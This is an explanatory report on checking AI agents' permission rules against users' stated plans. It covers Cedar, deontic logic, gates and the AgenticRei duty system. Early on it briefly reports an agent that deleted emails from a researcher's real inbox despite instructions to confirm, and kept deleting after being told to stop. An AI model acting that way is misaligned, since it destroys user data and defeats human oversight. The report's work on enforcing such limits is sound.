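# Checking AI agents' permission rules against what users say they intend to do

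## Permission rules, declared plans and the question a check answers

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, use the term "AI agent" for any system that combines a large language model with non-AI components to call external tools. A tool is a single operation that a service offers the model, such as reading a file, sending an email or paying a bill. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to services, each tool has a name and a schema that lists the inputs it expects. A tool call supplies the name and the inputs, such as the name of the payment tool, the company to pay and the amount. The model decides which calls to make, and ordinary programs carry them out. The standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

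Consumer agents now get access to people's inboxes, browsers and payment accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026), so a mistake can cost money or expose private documents. Telling the agent to be careful is weak protection. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

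A permission rule allows or forbids a class of tool calls, or sends them to a person for approval. It differs from an instruction because a program outside the model applies it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a prompt affects what the model attempts, but only the permission settings change what the program allows.

### How a rule set decides a request

A rule set is all the permission rules in force for an agent, together with their defaults (what happens when no rule applies) and their precedence (which rule takes priority when two conflict). It determines the outcome of each request. A request is one attempted action, described by who acts, what they do, what they do it to, and the circumstances. In Cedar, an open-source language for writing such rules, these four parts are called principal, action, resource and context.

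Cedar's procedure is short. If any forbidding rule matches the request, the decision is deny. If none does and at least one allowing rule matches, the decision is allow. In all remaining cases the decision is deny. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, express the same logic as a formula for the policy language of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. With A₁ to Aₘ for the conditions of the allowing rules and D₁ to Dₙ for those of the forbidding rules, a request goes through exactly when

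(A₁ or … or Aₘ) and not (D₁ or … or Dₙ).

The order of the rules makes no difference. In an example from Cedar's documentation, Jane asks to view Kevin's photo, which is tagged "Private". One rule lets Jane do anything with that photo, and another forbids everyone except the owner from viewing private photos. Both rules match, and Cedar denies the request.

Two conventions apply here. The first, default deny, forbids whatever no rule allows, so a reader can learn what an agent may do from what the rules grant, without considering what they leave out. The second is that a prohibition overrides any allowance. Prohibiting an action that default deny already blocks is still useful, because the prohibition also holds against allowances added later. Cedar calls the two resulting kinds of denial implicit (nothing allows the request) and explicit (something forbids it). Adding a rule that allows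 the request fixes an implicit denial, but an explicit denial remains until somebody rewrites the prohibition.

Besides allow and deny rules, agents usually need ask rules, which send an action to a person for approval. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. This order holds even when a later rule is more specific, so an allow rule can't make an exception to a broader deny rule.

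An ask rule postpones the decision, and people write many of them. In Yan's study, 35 people without software backgrounds each wrote four standing rules for a simulated assistant, one each for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Of the 140 rules, 114 were ask rules. The assistant then attempted actions its user had not requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The ask rules sent 199 of these attempts back to the participants, who approved 133, an outcome nobody could have predicted from the rules alone.

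### A household and its plan for the day

The same example will serve throughout. A household has an agent with this rule set:

- The agent may read mail and files.
- It may pay listed payees, up to $500 a day in total.
- It may upload files to the accountant's portal.
- It may not email files from the tax folder to anyone outside the household.
- It must ask before deleting anything.
- The rule set denies everything else.

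Prohibitions override allowances, as in Cedar. These rules are not unusual. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the documentation for a product that controls agents, describes rules that keep a running total under a budget within a session, similar to the household's daily limit.

This morning the user tells the agent what the day should bring:

1. Collect the receipts.
2. Get them to the accountant.
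3. Pay the accountant's $320 fee and a $240 tax bill. Both payees are on the list.
4. Delete the duplicate scans.

A declaration is a user's statement, in words or in a form, of what they intend to do or to have done for them. Some declarations are formal from the start. Under AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, a trusted screen obtains the user's informed consent to an intent and then creates a mandate that the user signs. Most declarations are ordinary sentences, which somebody has to turn into a declared plan, written as one or more steps that a program can formally check.

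The numbered list above only partly specifies what the agent will do, because "Get them to the accountant" names a result and leaves the means open. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) treat it as normal for the user to state a goal and the agent to pick the operations. They point out that permission for one way of reaching the goal need not cover another. Their example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or use a hosted service, but using the service means giving the records to another party, which requires separate permission. An agent can therefore reach the goal and still have exceeded its permissions, and when one way of reaching the goal is forbidden, another may be allowed.

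The check compares a declared plan with the existing rules, and declaring the plan does not change them, even when the same person wrote both. One could argue that a user who says "pay the tax bill" has permitted the payment, but the rules would restrict very little if every stated intention widened them. The rules may also come from a spouse, an employer or the agent's maker, and users often write their own rules to hold even when they are in a hurry.

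### Too loose and too tight

A rule set is too loose when it allows something the user did not want, and too tight when it blocks something the user set out to do. The same rule can be both, for different users. Michael and Roesner imagine a product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule would be too tight for a customer who books through a specialist travel service, and too loose for one who never wants to share those details.

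Backes and colleagues give a short example of rules that are too loose. A university course keeps its exam and the answers in one folder. The rules let everybody read the whole folder, except that students may not read the answers. Whoever wrote the rules was thinking of students and teaching assistants, but "everybody" includes the public, and the folder may also hold the class roster.

The main subject here is rules that are too tight, and rules can become too tight when someone tidies them up. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing site where a single rule lets people view and comment on photos they own, and on anybody's image files that are not private. A developer splits the rule into three for readability: owners may view and comment on their photos, anyone may view and comment on image files, and nobody may view or comment on private ones. Each rule is sensible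 alone, but together they lock owners out of their own private photos, because the prohibition overrides the owner's permission. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AutoCedar* that correctness is a property of the whole set of rules, since rules that each look reasonable can combine to permit or deny requests in ways nobody intended.

A tight rule can also stop an agent completely. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that turns written company policies into rules on tool calls. One retail policy required the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The system's first draft of the rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two customer look-ups that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past that step. An automatic pass over the draft rules caught the deadlock. Counting structural defects of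 all kinds, the pass repaired or rejected 7 of 53 drafts for the retail policies and 29 of 79 for an airline's.

Measuring only one of the two errors is misleading, because a rule set that forbids everything is never too loose. Yan therefore reports both the share of unrequested actions that a design blocked and the share of required actions that went ahead. The share of unrequested actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower for people who wrote standing rules than for people who approved each action, while completion of required actions stayed high in every group. The study provides too little evidence to conclude that ordinary users' rules tend to be too loose and seldom get in the way. Only 16 of the 140 rules were outright prohibitions, and 10 of those concerned private information, a category in which the simulated day contained no required actions. Only the other six could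 have blocked, by themselves, something the user needed.

### Checking in advance, testing and gating

There are several ways to find out what a rule set does, and they differ in when they happen and how much they cover.

Testing means picking some requests and checking whether the rules allow them. If a $50 payment to a listed payee goes through, that doesn't show whether the rules would allow a payment of $501 or a payment to someone not on the list. More tests help, but nobody can try every request. Backes and colleagues report that AWS customers who tried to enumerate all possible requests soon found the task intractable.

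A check in advance covers all possible requests without trying them one at a time. It translates the rule set into a logical formula, such as the one given earlier, and hands it to a solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be made true and gives an instance if it can. To find out whether anyone but the owner can ever view a private photo, one asks the solver for a request in which a non-owner views a private photo and the rules say allow. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the answer holds for every user and every photo, including ones that don't exist yet. If one does exist, the solver produces it, and the author can see exactly what went wrong. The same machinery can look for requests that the rules ought to allow and don't. (Later sections put such demands as floors, which the rules must allow, and ceilings, which bound what they may allow.)

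The problem that Backes and colleagues solve is PSPACE-complete when the rules contain wildcards, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Still, their tool, Zelkova, answered 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds, and AWS services were calling it many millions of times a day. For Cedar, AWS has also proved that the translation into formulas is accurate, so if the analysis confirms a property, it holds for all requests, and if the analysis reports a failure, some real request violates the property.

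A gate sits between the model and its tools while the agent is running and decides whether to allow each call as it arrives. The AWS product does this for all traffic through its gateway. An agent needs a gate even if its rules have been checked in advance, because that check only evaluates the rules and can't block a call. Its result applies to the agent's behaviour only if the gate enforces the rules correctly. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, 11 had some formal basis for stating rules, and none came with a proof that the enforcement was correct.

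A gate checks one step at a time, so it can allow the first step of a plan even if the fourth is impossible. By the time it refuses a step, the earlier ones have already happened. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that blocking an unsafe action prevents a violation but can leave the agent stranded, sometimes in a state from which it cannot recover. In their system, the agent writes a plan, which is verified against the rules before the first tool call, and a gate then checks the agent's actions in case it departs from the plan. On 207 tasks, the system broke none of the formalised rules and completed, on average, 1.7 times as many tasks as the best alternatives. This is good evidence that checking the plan in advance is worth the effort.

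The plan in *Soteria*, however, is the agent's own. When verification fails, the agent repairs the plan and tries again until it runs out of attempts. Repeated failures might mean that the rules make the task impossible or only that the model plans badly. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model reads the user's task before work starts and writes a set of rules for that task alone, which a gate then enforces on every call. This method derives the rules from what the user said but does not establish that they allow the task to be completed.

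For the household, the question is whether the rules block the declared plan, meaning that no way of carrying out its four steps complies with them. The agent may read every receipt. It could reach the accountant by mail or through the portal, and the rules for the two differ. Both payees are on the list, but the $500 limit applies to the day's total. The deletion depends on an answer that nobody has given yet, but a check that runs this morning still has to report something about it.

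## What "permitted" means in deontic logic

At a gate, "permitted" means only that the rules return "allow" for a request. A declared plan is harder to judge because it uses ordinary words, doesn't fully specify how it will be carried out, and has several steps. Two people can disagree about whether the same rules permit the same plan without either being wrong, because they may mean different things by "permitted". Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, offers several exact definitions of the word.

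### Standard deontic logic

The modern subject goes back to von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951), which links the three notions: what we ought to do is what we may not leave undone. Write O p for "it is obligatory that p", P p for "it is permitted that p" and F p for "it is forbidden that p", where p stands for a sentence such as "the tax bill gets paid today". If we start from O, the other two follow:

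P p = not O(not p)

F p = O(not p)

The household may pay the tax bill if it has no duty to leave it unpaid. One can also start from permission and define O p (p is obligatory) as not P(not p). An act is optional when both doing it and not doing it are permitted, as in von Wright's example of smoking in a smoking compartment.

Most later work builds on standard deontic logic or criticizes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains the system with possible worlds. Each world is one way the day could go, and a world counts as ideal simply if everyone in it meets their obligations. O p is true if p holds in all the ideal worlds, P p if it holds in at least one, and F p if it holds in none.

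Three principles govern O, on top of ordinary logic:

- If O(p → q) and O p, then O q.
- If p is a truth of logic, then O p.
- If O p, then not O(not p).

The last of these excludes contradictory duties. In terms of worlds, it guarantees that at least one ideal world exists. But real rule sets contain conflicts, which the next section covers.

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, translated this system into a form that an existing theorem prover accepts, so a machine can reason in it. One of their examples has two hospital robots, one that can end a patient's life support and another that can delay pain medication. They formalised four ethical codes and tested whether each guarantees the best outcome by assuming that the code was in force, adding the statement that something other than the best outcome is permitted, and looking for a contradiction.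 Only the strictest code, which obliges both robots to keep up the patient's care, produced one. The same method would work for a household's rules, provided that P in the formula means what the household means by "may".

### When the rules are silent

In standard deontic logic, everything is obligatory, optional or forbidden. This follows from the definitions, since whatever isn't forbidden is permitted. Written rules, however, may not cover a case their author never thought about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a website storing people's search data before any legal authority had commanded, prohibited or permitted the practice.

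Rules can therefore permit an action in two senses. Weak permission means that nothing forbids the action, while explicit permission means that some rule grants it.

Suppose the household's agent wants to email the accountant a question about the fee. The message has no attachment, so the rule against emailing files from the tax folder doesn't apply. The rules let the agent read mail, but none lets it send mail. If we ignore the last line of the rule set, which denies everything else, the agent may send the message on the weak reading but not on the explicit one.

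Now put the last line back. Silence then counts as a prohibition, so saying that nothing forbids a request amounts to saying that

some rule grants it, and no rule forbids it.

The previous section gave this formula for allowing a request. Under default deny, an action is therefore weakly permitted exactly when a rule explicitly permits it and no prohibition overrides that permission. The two readings of the accountant message now agree, and the agent may not send it. The opposite convention, which allows whatever no rule forbids, would also remove the disagreement, but the agent could then send the message.

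Pucella and Weissman write in *Reasoning about Dynamic Policies* that most formal languages for access rules assume default deny. They also see a use for leaving some actions neither permitted nor forbidden, since this makes it easier to merge the rules of two authorities that govern the same system. If a spouse's rules don't cover email and an employer's rules allow it, treating the omission as a prohibition creates a conflict that neither intended.

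*An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (Castro, Cassano and colleagues, 2019) uses a logic from Krister Segerberg that treats "permitted" and "forbidden" as separate labels, so an action can have neither. A request under an ask rule seems to fit this case until the person answers. The paper adds default assumptions that later information can cancel. In its example, a self-driving car may drive on a road, and by default a car that may drive there may also overtake. If the car learns that overtaking isn't permitted, say because of roadworks, that conclusion no longer holds. Agents' rule sets behave in a similar way, since a new allow rule can cancel an implicit denial. A verdict about a plan therefore applies to the rule set at the time of the check, and somebody has to run the check again after any change.

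"You may" is also ambiguous because it can either create a permission, when the speaker has the authority to do so, or report one that already exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "You may park here for one hour", which could come from an official granting permission on the spot or from a passer-by who has read the sign. A checker's "permitted" always reports what the rules already contain, as the passer-by does, while a user who tells the agent "you may" is usually trying to grant permission.

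### Free choice permission

Suppose the user tells the agent, "You may email the receipts or upload them." Most people would take this to mean that the agent may do either. Standard deontic logic gives the sentence a weaker meaning. P(email or upload) is true if some ideal world contains an email or an upload, so an ideal world with an upload is enough. The household's rules allow the upload but deny the email, because no rule lets the agent send mail. The formula is therefore true under those rules, even though the sentence as the user meant it is false.

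An obvious remedy is to add the missing inference as an axiom, usually called the free choice principle:

P(p or q) → (P p and P q)

The result is a disaster. Let "leak" stand for the agent emailing the whole tax folder to a stranger.

1. P(upload). This is the premise: the agent may upload the receipts.
2. upload → (upload or leak). This is a truth of ordinary logic.
3. P(upload) → P(upload or leak). This follows from line 2, because in the standard system permission passes from a statement to whatever it logically implies.
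4. P(upload or leak). This follows from lines 1 and 3.
5. P(upload or leak) → (P(upload) and P(leak)). This is the free choice principle.
6. P(leak). This follows from lines 4 and 5.

The argument works whatever "leak" stands for, so if anything is permitted, everything is. The standard system requires the step at line 3, though it may look suspicious. If p implies q, then avoiding q requires avoiding p, so a duty to avoid q implies a duty to avoid p. It follows that if there is no duty to avoid p, there is no duty to avoid q, which is what line 3 needs.

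The problem is worse in full standard deontic logic, which becomes inconsistent when the free choice principle is added. The full system makes every truth of logic obligatory and therefore permitted, so there is always something to put in line 1. If a contradiction replaces "leak", line 6 makes the contradiction permitted. That means nobody has a duty to avoid it, but the standard system includes a duty to avoid it.

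Even without the new principle, line 3 sounds wrong to many people. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, gives the example of a child who may eat an apple. It would be odd to conclude that the child may eat an apple or drink alcohol. The inference is harmless as long as "P(p or q)" means only that at least one of the two is permitted, but a child who hears the conclusion could take it as permission to drink alcohol.

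Shubert (2019), in a doctoral thesis on the problem, sorts the proposed repairs into pragmatic ones, which appeal to how people use the sentence, and semantic ones, which change what it means. Schulz (2005), in *A pragmatic solution for the paradox of free choice permission*, derives the extra inference by assuming that the speaker follows the ordinary maxims of cooperative conversation and knows what is permitted. A cooperative speaker who knew that only uploading was allowed would have said so. This repair is attractive because it leaves the logic unchanged, but it requires a speaker, and a rule file has none. Whoever translates the user's sentence into rules must therefore draw the inference and write separate allow rules for email and uploading.

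In *Free Choice in Deontic Inquisitive Semantics (DIS)*, Aher argues from legal language that the inference is part of the sentence's meaning. Any such account has to deal with negation. "You may not email the receipts or upload them" forbids both. But if "you may email or upload" simply meant that both are permitted, its denial would mean only that they aren't both permitted, and the agent could still do one of them. Aher aims to account for both sentences. Standard logic gets only the negative one right, so a translator that handles prohibitions well may still mishandle permissions.

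Another semantic repair gives "permitted" a more demanding definition. Let d stand for "all the rules' demands are met". Then the standard notion and its rival look like this:

- standard permission: it is possible that p and d are both true
- free choice permission: necessarily, if p is true, then d is true

*Obligation, Free Choice and the Logic of Weakest Permissions* (Anglberger, Gratzl and Roy, 2015) calls the demanding version the open reading, on which "p is permitted" means that every way of bringing about p is permitted. If every way of emailing or uploading is permitted, then so is every way of emailing and every way of uploading, so the free choice principle holds. It no longer follows that leaking is permitted, because line 3 fails. Every way of uploading can be permitted even if some ways of leaking are not.

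However, loosely described acts are almost never permitted under the open reading. One way to upload the receipts is to do it while leaking the tax folder. If every way of uploading is permitted, so is that one. The household forbids the leak, so the agent may not, in this sense, upload the receipts unless doing both is impossible.

One possible way to avoid the problem is to apply permission to actions instead of sentences. *The paradoxes of permission* (Gabbay, Gammaitoni and Sun, 2013) builds a new theory of action for this purpose and uses separate operators for permitted actions and permitted propositions. Segerberg's logic, which Castro and colleagues use, also applies its operators to actions. Under its axioms, a choice between two actions is permitted exactly when both are permitted, and forbidden exactly when both are forbidden. These axioms handle the household's positive and negative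 sentences correctly because "forbidden" no longer means "not permitted".

Segerberg's logic still has a drawback. If an action is permitted, so is performing it together with any other action, and the same holds for prohibition. So if uploading is permitted and leaking is forbidden, doing them at once is permitted and forbidden. Under a further axiom, only impossible actions can be both permitted and forbidden, so the logic implies that the agent can't upload and leak at once. This may be acceptable for a gate that receives one tool call at a time, because it never has to evaluate the combination, but the conclusion is plainly false for an agent that works on several things in parallel.

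All these difficulties come from descriptions that cover many cases. If a request specifies every detail relevant to the rules, there is only one way to carry it out as far as the rules are concerned, so asking whether some way is permitted is the same as asking whether every way is. "Get the receipts to the accountant" can be carried out in many ways, and the two questions can have different answers because the rules may permit some of those ways but not others.

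### Permitted actions and sequences

A logic that applies permission to actions must specify which part of an action determines whether it is permitted. An early logic by the computer scientist John-Jules Meyer uses the end state, so an action is forbidden if it necessarily leads to a state of violation. Pucella and Weissman repeat a well-known objection. Suppose that nobody may murder the president, and that a murderer goes to jail. The state in which the murderer is in jail seems a good one under the rules, so the sequence "murder the president, then go to jail" is permitted when judged by its end state. By the same test, an agent would be permitted to leak the tax folder and then remove every trace of the leak.

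In the logic van der Meyden proposes in *The Dynamic Logic of Permission* (1990; journal version 1996), permission depends on the steps taken as well as the outcome. As Pucella and Weissman describe it, a system consists of states connected by transitions, each labelled with an action and coloured green (permitted) or red (forbidden). A sequence is green only if every transition in it is green, so a sequence with one forbidden step is not permitted, even if its outcome is good.

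Actions combine in three ways: do a and then b, do either a or b, or repeat a some number of times. For an action a and a result r, the logic has two permission operators:

- Perm(a) r is true if at least one way of doing a is green all the way and ends in r.
- FreePerm(a) r is true if every way of doing a that ends in r is green all the way.

In Pucella and Weissman's example, Alice wants a file and can either download it from the network or copy it from a disk. The rules permit only copying. For "downloading or copying", Perm is true because one of the options is permitted, and FreePerm is false because the other is forbidden.

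The household's second step has the same form. Let "deliver" be the choice between emailing the receipts and uploading them, with the result that the accountant has them. Perm(deliver) is true because the upload is green, and FreePerm(deliver) is false because the email is red. Someone who asks whether the rules permit delivering the receipts could correctly be told either yes or no.

The two operators obey different laws:

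- Perm(a or b) r is equivalent to Perm(a) r or Perm(b) r.
- FreePerm(a or b) r is equivalent to FreePerm(a) r and FreePerm(b) r.

Free choice holds for FreePerm but not for Perm, and one consistent system can contain both. The six-line argument fails because the step that adds an alternative is valid only for Perm, while the step that splits the alternatives is valid only for FreePerm. This repair is the most useful one here because it lets a checker test the same rules for either kind of permission.

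For sequences, Perm obeys the law that Perm(a then b) r is equivalent to Perm(a)(Perm(b) r). This means that some permitted way of doing a must lead to a state where some permitted way of doing b ends in r. The permission for b is therefore judged in the state after a, so two actions can each be permitted in the starting state but not one after the other.

FreePerm implies Perm only when there is at least one way of doing a that ends in r. If there is none, FreePerm(a) r is true for lack of counterexamples, while Perm(a) r is false. Suppose the accountant has closed the portal and given up email. There is then no way to deliver the receipts, so it is true that every way is permitted. A checker that tests only whether every way is permitted can approve a plan that nobody can carry out.

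Pucella and Weissman think many computer applications don't need the distinction, and their own examples use only Perm. That is reasonable for a program whose steps are fixed in advance. But a language model given a goal chooses its own steps, and it may choose a forbidden one.

They add two operators to the logic for hypothetical changes to the rules. Grant is used to check what would hold if certain transitions became permitted, and Revoke to check what would hold if they became forbidden. Before issuing a child an adult library card, a librarian could use Grant to find out what else the child could reach with it. A household could use it to check whether letting the agent email the accountant would unblock a plan, and what else that would allow. Grant covers only single transitions. If Alice may go from school to home in one step, it doesn't follow that she may go by way of the docks,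 even though that trip has the same start and end. Given a finite model that is already written out, a program can check any formula of this logic in time polynomial in the size of the model, the rules and the formula.

### When the result depends on somebody else

So far the agent has acted alone, but whether an action achieves its aim often depends on what others do. Shi introduces the problem with two factories on a river. The small one, upstream, may dump up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and the fish die if the two together dump more than 100. If the large factory dumps 20 grams, it ensures that the fish survive, because the total can't exceed 80. If it dumps 60 grams, it only admits of their survival, which then depends on the small factory dumping no more than 40. The large factory ensures survival with any amount up to 40 grams and admits of it with any amount up to 100.

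Now the city permits the factory to dump any amount as long as the fish aren't killed. This could mean any amount that ensures the fish survive, which would make the limit 40 grams, or any amount that leaves their survival possible, which would make it 100. Combining this distinction with the one between "some" and "every" gives Shi's four agentive permissions, which concern what an agent can bring about. The table shows how they apply to four possible rules.

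| Amounts permitted (grams a day) | Some permitted amount ensures survival | Some permitted amount admits of survival | Every amount that ensures survival is permitted | Every amount that admits of survival is permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0 to 100 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 30 or more | yes | yes | no | no |
| 50 or more | no | yes | no | no |

The last two rows come from contracts that oblige the factory to dump at least a certain amount. Shi calls the "some" forms weak permissions and the "every" forms strong permissions. Other writers use "strong permission" for what this report calls explicit permission. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but a rule can explicitly permit one way of doing something without permitting every way.

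Shi proves that none of the four forms can be defined through the other three. With a single agent and no chance involved, ensuring a result and admitting of it are the same, so the four forms reduce to two. Those two, "some" and "every", still can't be defined through each other, so the two questions remain distinct even in this simpler setting.

For the household, the other party might be the accountant's portal, which can reject a file, or the user, who can refuse a request. The fourth step of the declared plan is to delete the duplicate scans, and the agent must ask first. The agent is permitted to ask. Asking could lead to the deletion, since the user might say yes, but it doesn't ensure it. So the agent has permission to bring about the deletion on one of Shi's readings but not on another.

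Checking these permissions is fast if the model is small. To find all the states in which a formula holds, Shi's algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the model, counted as its states, its transitions and the actions available in each state. Shi leaves rules that span several steps to future work, such as a rule that a child may eat one ice cream a day, where eating one in the morning affects what is permitted in the afternoon. A model can handle such rules if each state records what has already happened, but this can make the model very large. The household's daily limit of $500, counted in cents, requires keeping track of 50,001 possible totals, and every other fact that the rules depend on multiplies the number again. Later sections discuss solvers, which work on formulas and don't need to list the states.

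### What a checker has to state

The rules block a declared plan exactly when Perm is false of it. Rules that allow the upload but deny the email therefore don't block the household's second step. Perm isn't enough for someone who wants to hand over the goal and stop supervising, because the agent may take a forbidden way even when a permitted one exists. With a gate in place, an agent that tries to email the receipts gets a refusal and can try the portal next. Without one, the household would need to know that every way of carrying out the plan is permitted, and have proof that at least one way exists.

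The checker must also state how it treats actions the rules don't mention. If it reads the household's rules without their last line, it will conclude that the agent may send the accountant a question, but the gate will refuse the message. Misreading "permitted" in this way produces a wrong prediction about the agent, which careful reasoning afterward can't correct.

Finally, the checker has to state which results it treats as within the agent's power to bring about. If it reports that the rules permit steps 1, 2 and 4, this might mean that one route is allowed and another blocked for the receipts, and that the outcome for the scans depends entirely on the user's answer. A household that sees both marked "permitted" could reasonably expect to come home to an empty duplicates folder, but instead find a request for approval that has been waiting since the morning.

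## Duties, exemptions and conflicting rules

Suppose the household adds a rule that the agent must record each payment in the household ledger by midnight. This rule requires a request after a payment has happened, rather than allowing or forbidding one. A gate that only allows or denies requests can let the payment through, but it can't enforce the rule if the agent never tries to open the ledger, because there is no request to allow or deny.

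*Permission to Speak* (Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes access control, which checks whether the rules permit a requested action, from conformance, which means that everyone does what the rules require of them. When a rule set contains duties, a declared plan must pass both tests to comply with it.

### Duties, exemptions and rules about rules

*A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, by Kagal, Finin and Joshi, introduced Rei, a language for writing rules about people and devices that meet on wireless networks. Rei has permissions, prohibitions, obligations (duties to act) and dispensations (exemptions from those duties). In the paper's example, John no longer has to pay alimony after his ex-wife remarries. An exemption doesn't forbid anything, so he may still pay.

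An agent often takes on a duty by doing something it was free not to do. In *Rei Ontology Specifications, Ver 2.0*, Kagal attaches such a duty to a permission, and the duty becomes active only after somebody uses that permission. A duty can also carry a sanction, such as a new duty that takes effect if nobody fulfils the original one.

Rei also has rules about other rules. These can rank two rules, or two whole policies, so that federal rules override state rules, for example. They can also set a general preference for permissions over prohibitions, or the reverse.

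A gate can stop a forbidden payment, but it can't make an agent carry out a duty such as writing in a ledger. Irwin, Yu and Winsborough (2006) conclude in *On the Modeling and Analysis of Obligations* that every duty needs a time window, because a duty without a deadline can never be broken. They describe a duty by who must act, what action they must take, what they must act on, and when the window opens and closes. An unfulfilled duty is pending until the window closes.

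### AgenticRei

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, apply Rei to AI agents. Their prototype, AgenticRei, handles permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, and it processes each action in three steps:

1. **Extract.** The program intercepts a tool call, or a message to another agent, and reduces it to who acts, what they do and what they do it to. It also collects any credentials that came with the request and discards those from issuers the policy doesn't trust.
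2. **Evaluate.** A logic engine outside the language model compares the action with the rules. It returns "permit", "prohibit" or "default deny", plus any duties attached to the permission. Errors and timeouts also produce "default deny".
3. **Apply.** If the verdict is "permit", the action goes ahead and the agent receives the text of the duty along with the tool's result. Otherwise the agent gets a message about the violation. A separate component records each duty with its deadline and raises an alarm if the deadline passes.

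Five example policies show what the language can express:

- Any agent may read public documents, and none may delete user records. Joshi and colleagues accept that ordinary rule languages can do this too.
- An agent may install software on a managed computer, but must then notify the chief information security officer.
- Nobody may export regulated data, except that an agent with a credential from the compliance authority may. A priority rule ranks this permission above the prohibition.
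- No agent may read protected health information. The engine knows that a treatment plan is a kind of health information, so the author doesn't have to list treatment plans.
- A payments agent may not make high-value payments unless the treasury has approved them. An approved payment creates a duty to file a report with the financial authorities within 15 days, and an exemption removes that duty for certain customers.

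The payment policy is also flawed because it blocks small payments made without the treasury's approval, unless another policy allows them. Its prohibition concerns only large payments, but the only permission it grants requires approval, and default deny blocks everything else.

In preliminary measurements on a single machine, each decision took under 10 milliseconds, including less than 1 millisecond for the logic engine, which is fast enough to check every tool call before it runs. The evidence for the rest of the design is weaker, because it comes from worked examples and not from a trial with working agents. The prototype only simulates credential checks by comparing the issuer's name with the trusted ones, without verifying a cryptographic signature. Its designers are still connecting it to the software that runs agents in production.

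### Can existing languages do this?

The rule language XACML can express duties, which it calls obligations, as well as permissions and prohibitions. Axiomatics' *Obligations and advice*, the documentation of a commercial product, shows a rule that notifies a patient and logs the access whenever it permits someone to open a record. Joshi and colleagues argue that three widely used rule languages, Cedar, Rego and XACML, cover only permission and prohibition, but later in the same paper they acknowledge that XACML has obligations. They say it has no way to follow a duty through to its deadline. Products differ in who has to act on the duty. One Ping Identity service returns the duty with the decision and leaves the client to carry it out.

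Cedar rules can't express duties, but the surrounding program can add them. A Cedar rule can carry annotations that other services can read and that don't affect the decision. Cedar's answer to a request also lists the rules that decided it. A gate could look up the rule that allowed a payment, find the annotation "log by midnight" and start a timer. This would reproduce the software-installation example with a little extra code, but an analysis of the Cedar rules alone would not cover the duty.

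The other workaround, which Joshi and colleagues mention themselves, is to write separate rules about recorded history. The gate counts payments that have no ledger entry and includes the count in each request. A Cedar rule then forbids any payment while the count is above zero, so the agent can't make a second payment until it has logged the first. But the rule has no effect after the last payment of the day, since Cedar only evaluates rules when a request arrives. Somebody also has to keep the count correct. Paier and Miculan warn that moving such records into application code brings back the entanglement that rule languages were meant to remove, and can create security holes. Their language, Strobilus, works alongside Cedar and keeps the records with the rules.

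Priorities are easier to imitate in Cedar. A prohibition there always overrides a permission, but its author can add an "unless" clause. For example, a rule could say that nobody may export regulated data unless the compliance authority has issued a credential. Combined with a permission for holders of that credential, this rule allows the same exports as the AgenticRei policy. However, somebody has to rewrite the prohibition in Cedar, whereas a priority rule lets a higher authority rank two departments' rules without editing either.

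So the claim is right about what these languages can state directly, but much weaker about what a system built on them can enforce. Deadlines and alarms need extra components in every case, and AgenticRei's advantage is that it includes those components.

### A duty that blocks a permitted plan

Now trace the ledger rule through the household's rule set, in which no rule lets the agent write to the ledger. Take only the accountant's $320 fee, which is within the daily limit. A system like AgenticRei would handle it as follows:

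1. The agent asks to pay the accountant. A permission matches and no prohibition does, so the payment goes through. The agent now has a duty to log it by midnight.
2. The agent asks to write the entry in the ledger. No permission matches, so the verdict is "default deny".
3. Midnight passes and the alarm goes off.

Each verdict is correct for its request, but the household has paid and the rules have made a breach unavoidable. Like other gates, AgenticRei checks each action as it happens and doesn't prove in advance that a declared plan can be completed. Joshi and colleagues identify the lack of such static analysis as a gap in Rei. The Rei specification lets an author list test cases and try temporary changes to the rules, but that would catch this problem only if someone had thought to test the ledger.

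Standard deontic logic treats the same rules differently because it holds that whatever is obligatory is permitted. The duty to log therefore implies permission to log, which contradicts default deny, under which there is no such permission. *PolicyKG* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to translate institutional policies into logic, adopts this principle on the grounds that a requirement implicitly allows what it requires. Although that is a fair reading of what most rule-writers intend, a gate that doesn't follow the principle will still refuse the ledger entry, and a checker that assumes the principle will wrongly predict that the agent can write the entry. In Rei, a duty doesn't imply permission to perform it, which matches how such gates behave.

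Irwin and colleagues would stop the process at step 1, because they hold that a system should deny an action if it can tell that the action would create a duty nobody can fulfil. On this view, the rules block the household's payment even though a permission covers it and no prohibition applies. The system should also deny a declared plan to make the payment, because no way of paying complies with the whole rule set.

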